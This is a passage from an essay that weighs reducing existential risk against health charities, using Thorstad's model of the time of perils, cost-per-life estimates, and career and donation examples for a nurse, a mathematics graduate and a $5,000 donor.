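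The warning is persuasive as a limit on what people may do, but it is a much weaker reason to avoid the subject, since making laboratories safer or detecting outbreaks harms nobody and helps people alive today. One reader was surprised by the comparison with the Nazis but agreed that the consequences of publicising a moral view are relevant to judging it. Singer's advice would also exclude some harmless work. A donor who follows it would give low priority to a vault of seeds and tools that a few survivors might need in 300 years, because the vault does almost nothing for people today.

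### How much is the future worth?

The invented figure of 10 million billion people is based on the assumption that humanity will last a very long time once it survives the present danger. Thorstad (2022) questions that assumption in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, building on a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. *High risk, low reward* develops the argument further.

In the simple version of the model, every century of human existence is worth the same amount, *v*, and humanity faces the same risk of extinction, *r*, in each. It enjoys the value of this century only if it survives, which has a probability of 1 − *r*. It enjoys the value of the next century with a probability of (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected value of the whole future is

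*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

If *r* is 20%, this comes to 0.8/0.2, so the future is worth 4*v*, or four centuries like this one. If *r* is 0.1%, it is worth 999*v*.

Now suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves later risks as they were. With *f* = 0.1, for example, a risk of 20% falls to 18%. The gain follows in three steps:

1. The chance of surviving this century rises by *f* × *r*, which is two percentage points in the example.
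2. If humanity survives, it has this century's value and the prospect of the later ones, worth *v* + *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* in total. This simplifies to *v*/*r*.
3. The gain is the extra chance multiplied by what survival is worth, or *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

The gain from cutting this century's risk by 10% does not depend on *r*. When *r* is high, the cut removes more danger, but humanity can also expect to survive for a proportionally shorter time afterwards. Even removing all of this century's risk would gain only *v*, the value of one century. If people can instead remove a fixed number of percentage points, the work is worth less when risk is high. Cutting the risk by a tenth of a percentage point gains 0.5*v* when *r* is 0.2%, but only 0.005*v* when *r* is 20%.

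Thorstad also tries more generous assumptions. If the second century is worth twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on, a 10% cut in a 20% risk gains 0.5*v* instead of 0.1*v*. If someone could cut the risk by 10% in every century, the gain would be about 0.56*v*. Both gains are larger but still far from astronomical.

The gain is much larger if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 20% next century, then falls permanently to 0.1% per century. Once the risk has fallen, the future is worth 999*v*. The 10% cut adds two percentage points to the chance of surviving this century, and humanity then has an 80% chance of surviving the next one. So the gain from reaching safety is 0.02 × 0.8 × 999*v*, or about 16*v*, compared with 0.1*v* in the simple model. The table shows how this result depends on the length of the dangerous period and the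 risk afterwards.

| Risk per century after the danger passes | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 16*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 160*v* | 26.9*v* | 0.1*v* |

Thorstad compares this with a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts for one weekend, she should try hard to survive it, because a long life may follow. If it lasts all year, she will almost certainly die whatever she does, and would do better to enjoy the time she has.

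Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so soon or so far. He has reservations about the Kuznets curve for risk, and he examines Ord's hope that humanity will acquire virtues such as unity and patience. A country with 5% of the world's people would have twenty times as many people to consider if it protected everyone instead of only its own citizens. For India or China, the increase would be less than sevenfold. Thorstad thinks a twentyfold increase in concern would help, but would fall far short of what the astronomical case requires.

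Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI itself will end the dangerous period, perhaps by giving one authority the power to manage every other risk. Someone who mainly fears AI may expect this, and so may believe the dangerous period will be short for reasons he has not tried to answer. But a world under one authority might be a terrible place to live, in which case surviving the dangerous period would be worth much less than 999*v*.

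The simple model doesn't show that poverty relief is better, either. If the population stays at 8 billion, a century contains 800 billion years of human life. In the model, a one-in-a-trillion cut in this century's risk is worth about ten months of one person's life, and a one-in-a-billion cut is worth 800 years, so a donor needs to know how large a cut her money can buy.

### Counting only people alive now

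Someone who thinks the interests of people who may never be born should not count, or who is unsure, can still ask whether preventing extinction is a good way to save people who are already alive. About 8 billion people are alive, so reducing the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million of them on average. If that reduction cost $234 billion, saving each life would cost about $2,900.

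GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* estimates the cost per life saved for grants GiveWell directed between 2022 and 2024 at $3,500 for vitamin A supplements, $4,000 for malaria medicine, $4,500 for payments that encourage childhood vaccination and $5,500 for bed nets. On those figures, preventing extinction would cost slightly less per life saved than vitamin A supplements, the cheapest of the four.

But the $234 billion is a limit, not an estimate of what the reduction would cost. It is the most anyone could spend and still save lives more cheaply than GiveWell's charities did when a career adviser published the figure. With GiveWell's newer figures, the limit would be between $280 billion and $440 billion. The adviser did think $234 billion would probably be enough, since the world was then spending less than $300 million a year on the main priorities. He also expected the easiest gains to come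 first, so the first percentage point might cost $10 billion and the next more than $100 billion. In a later discussion, he thought there was a good chance that GiveWell's charities would save present lives more cheaply than the next donation to reduce existential risk.

Three direct estimates of the cost of saving a life differ by a factor of almost 280, mostly because of different guesses about how much the money would achieve. One rough estimate assumes that $3 billion spent over 30 years would remove a hundredth of a 10% risk from AI, which comes to $375 per life. A more cautious estimate for pandemics assumes that $250 billion would remove a hundredth of a 3% risk, which comes to about $104,000 per life. Shulman and Thornley's programme, which easily passes a US government cost-benefit test, would cost up to about $80,000 for each life it saved worldwide.

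*The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* makes the comparison in years of life. In a world with an average age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5, each person would lose about 32 years of life if extinction came tomorrow. The estimate assumes a 1% risk of extinction this century and a project that removes a hundredth of that risk for $1 billion a year. That spending would save roughly 330,000 years of life annually, at about $3,000 per year of life. The full model gives a range of $1,500 to $26,000, with a mean of $9,200.

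A child saved by a bed net might live another 60 years, so $5,500 buys a year of life for about $90, roughly a hundredth of $9,200. Some people would object that 1% is much too low an estimate of the risk. If the risk were one in six, as Ord has estimated for existential catastrophes of all kinds, and the same project still removed a hundredth of it, the project would buy a year of life for about $550, which is still about six times the cost with bed nets.

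For someone who counts only people alive today, the comparison also becomes less favourable to preventing extinction the later the extinction would happen. People alive today will gradually die of other causes, so an extinction in 2090 would mostly kill people who have not yet been born.

Counting later generations can reverse the result, even without astronomical assumptions. In Thorstad's simple model, removing a hundredth of this century's risk is worth a hundredth of a century, or 8 billion years of life. At $1 billion a year for 100 years, that is about $12.50 for each year of life, a seventh of the price of bed nets. This figure is the same whether the risk is 1% or 20%, but it depends on the guess about what $1 billion can achieve. If the true effect were a tenth as large, bed nets would be slightly cheaper again.

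GiveWell's figures are much better supported, but they are averages. In 2025, GiveWell generally considered opportunities it estimated to be at least eight times as cost-effective as its benchmark, while the average across its grants was 16 times the benchmark. The next dollar may therefore do about half as much good as the average one. GiveWell (2017) warns that its estimates have many limitations, so it also weighs an organisation's record and the strength of the evidence. Doubling the price of bed nets would not change the comparison for someone who counts only present people and accepts the $9,200 estimate. It also would not change the comparison for someone who believes that $3 billion would remove a hundredth of the risk from AI, because work on AI already looks much cheaper to her.

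### A public health nurse

Suppose a nurse runs vaccination clinics in a country where malaria and measles are common. She could keep her job, move to a team that watches for unusual outbreaks, or retrain to work on AI. Retraining would take years and leave most of her strengths unused. The average value of AI research is a poor guide to how valuable her own would be.

The outbreak team is a more serious alternative, because it needs people who can recognise an unfamiliar illness and persuade frightened families to cooperate. Joining it also fits Singer's advice, since catching measles early helps people now. Her choice depends partly on who would replace her. She can leave without much harm to the patients if ten qualified nurses want her job, but they would suffer far more if the clinics closed without her.

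Suppose, using invented numbers, that by staying at the clinics she saves two lives a year that her replacement would not, and that on the outbreak team she would save one a year from ordinary diseases. To make up the difference, each year of her work on the team would have to reduce the chance of a pandemic that kills 5 billion people by one in 5 billion. Nobody could measure such a small effect, but she can ask whether the team would notice a pathogen that no doctor had seen before, and whether anyone in the capital would act on its reports. If either answer is no, she should probably stay at the clinics.

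A nurse in a rich country might reach a different answer with the same values. Her hospital can probably replace her more easily, and an agency that plans for severe pandemics may be in the same city. She may also decide that caring for patients keeps her willing to work at all. That is a legitimate reason to stay, because someone who leaves a well-chosen job after two exhausting years may achieve less than someone who stays in a slightly worse one for 20 years.

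### A mathematics graduate

A new mathematics graduate has more freedom, because she has not yet invested in a profession. Her best options might be to look for AI safety research work immediately, do a doctorate first, or earn a high salary and donate part of it.

The choice between starting now and taking a doctorate depends on how soon transformative AI arrives. Suppose she could produce one unit of useful research a year if she started now, or two units a year after five years of study. If transformative AI arrives in eight years, starting now gives eight units and studying first gives six. If it arrives in 15 years, starting now gives 15 and studying first gives 20. The two plans are equal at ten years. Ord's median date was about 12 years away when he published it, so on his forecast the doctorate has a slightly better than even chance of producing more research.

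Early work may be worth more because fewer people are doing it. If each unit produced in the next five years counts as one and a half units, the plans break even at 12.5 years, which makes the choice almost even. The example understates the value of the doctorate, because students can do useful research before they graduate. A doctorate in mathematics would also remain valuable if she later decided that some other risk was worse, which protects her from the nearsightedness Ord described.

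She also has to consider who else wants the job. Kaufman and Coefficient Giving both describe a shortage of people, yet many research fellowships turn away almost all their applicants. Both can be true if the field is short of experienced people who can run projects and supervise beginners. Her taking a fellowship place helps the world less than it seems to if the next applicant is almost as good, but it helps a great deal if she is unusually able.

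She can't know which is true by thinking about it. She would learn more from a few months on a small research problem, with criticism from someone who understands the subject, than from another year of comparing causes. If she turns out to be an ordinary researcher but a very good statistician, she might do more good by checking the evidence for health programmes, even if she still believes that AI is the larger problem. The reader who replied to Ord similarly advised that excellent AI researchers should mostly do research and excellent recruiters should recruit.

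### A donor with $5,000

Personal fit matters less to a donor, because a nurse's dollar buys the same things as a mathematician's. The price matters much more. The table applies the earlier estimates to a single $5,000 gift, counting only people alive now.

| Use of the money | Assumed cost per life | Lives saved on average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vitamin A supplements (GiveWell) | $3,500 | 1.4 |
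| Bed nets (GiveWell) | $5,500 | 0.9 |
| Less extinction risk at $234 billion a point | $2,900 | 1.7 |
| Less AI risk, optimistic estimate | $375 | 13 |
| Shulman and Thornley's programme | up to $80,000 | at least 0.06 |
| Less pandemic risk, cautious estimate | $104,000 | 0.05 |

Suppose the donor thinks that either the optimistic estimate for AI is right or the true cost is $80,000. If she gives the optimistic estimate more than about a 6% chance, the gift to reduce AI risk saves more lives on average than bed nets. This low threshold should make her suspicious as well as hopeful, because the result depends on a single doubtful number, and few people can tell a 3% chance from a 10% chance in a case like this.

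Large funders affect what her money adds. Coefficient Giving's expected commitments to AI safety in 2026 are at least 200,000 times her gift. If she gives to a well-known AI safety group, she may only pay for something a large funder would have paid for anyway. She has an advantage if she knows a capable person with a small project that no funder's staff have had time to examine. Otherwise, she could give to a fund with the staff to look for such projects, or put the money aside while she learns more.

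Health charities have large funders too. Coefficient Giving has renewed its support for GiveWell's recommendations, and believes its funding of them has saved over 100,000 lives. It expects that after its 2026 grant, an extra dollar to GiveWell will do about as much good as it requires of its own grants. A small gift to a GiveWell charity is therefore unlikely to fill a gap that everyone else has overlooked, though it still pays for malaria nets.

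An individual donor has less reason than a government to divide money between causes. A government should divide its budget because the first billion dollars spent on a problem usually achieves more than the tenth. A gift of $5,000 is too small to use up the best opportunities in either field, so a donor who cares only about the average result should give it all to whichever she thinks is better. Kaufman's equal division of his efforts makes more sense over a lifetime, during which a growing movement needs some people to do visible good. A donor might also divide her gift because she doesn't know whether future people count as much as present ones and wants to respect both answers.

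She may also care about how likely she is to help anyone at all. At $6 each, $5,000 buys more than 800 nets, and some of the children who sleep under them will almost certainly avoid malaria as a result. The same amount given to prevent extinction will almost certainly make no difference to whether humanity survives, even if its average value is higher. Someone who wants the best average result should ignore this difference in likelihood, but many donors reasonably want more confidence that their money helped somebody.
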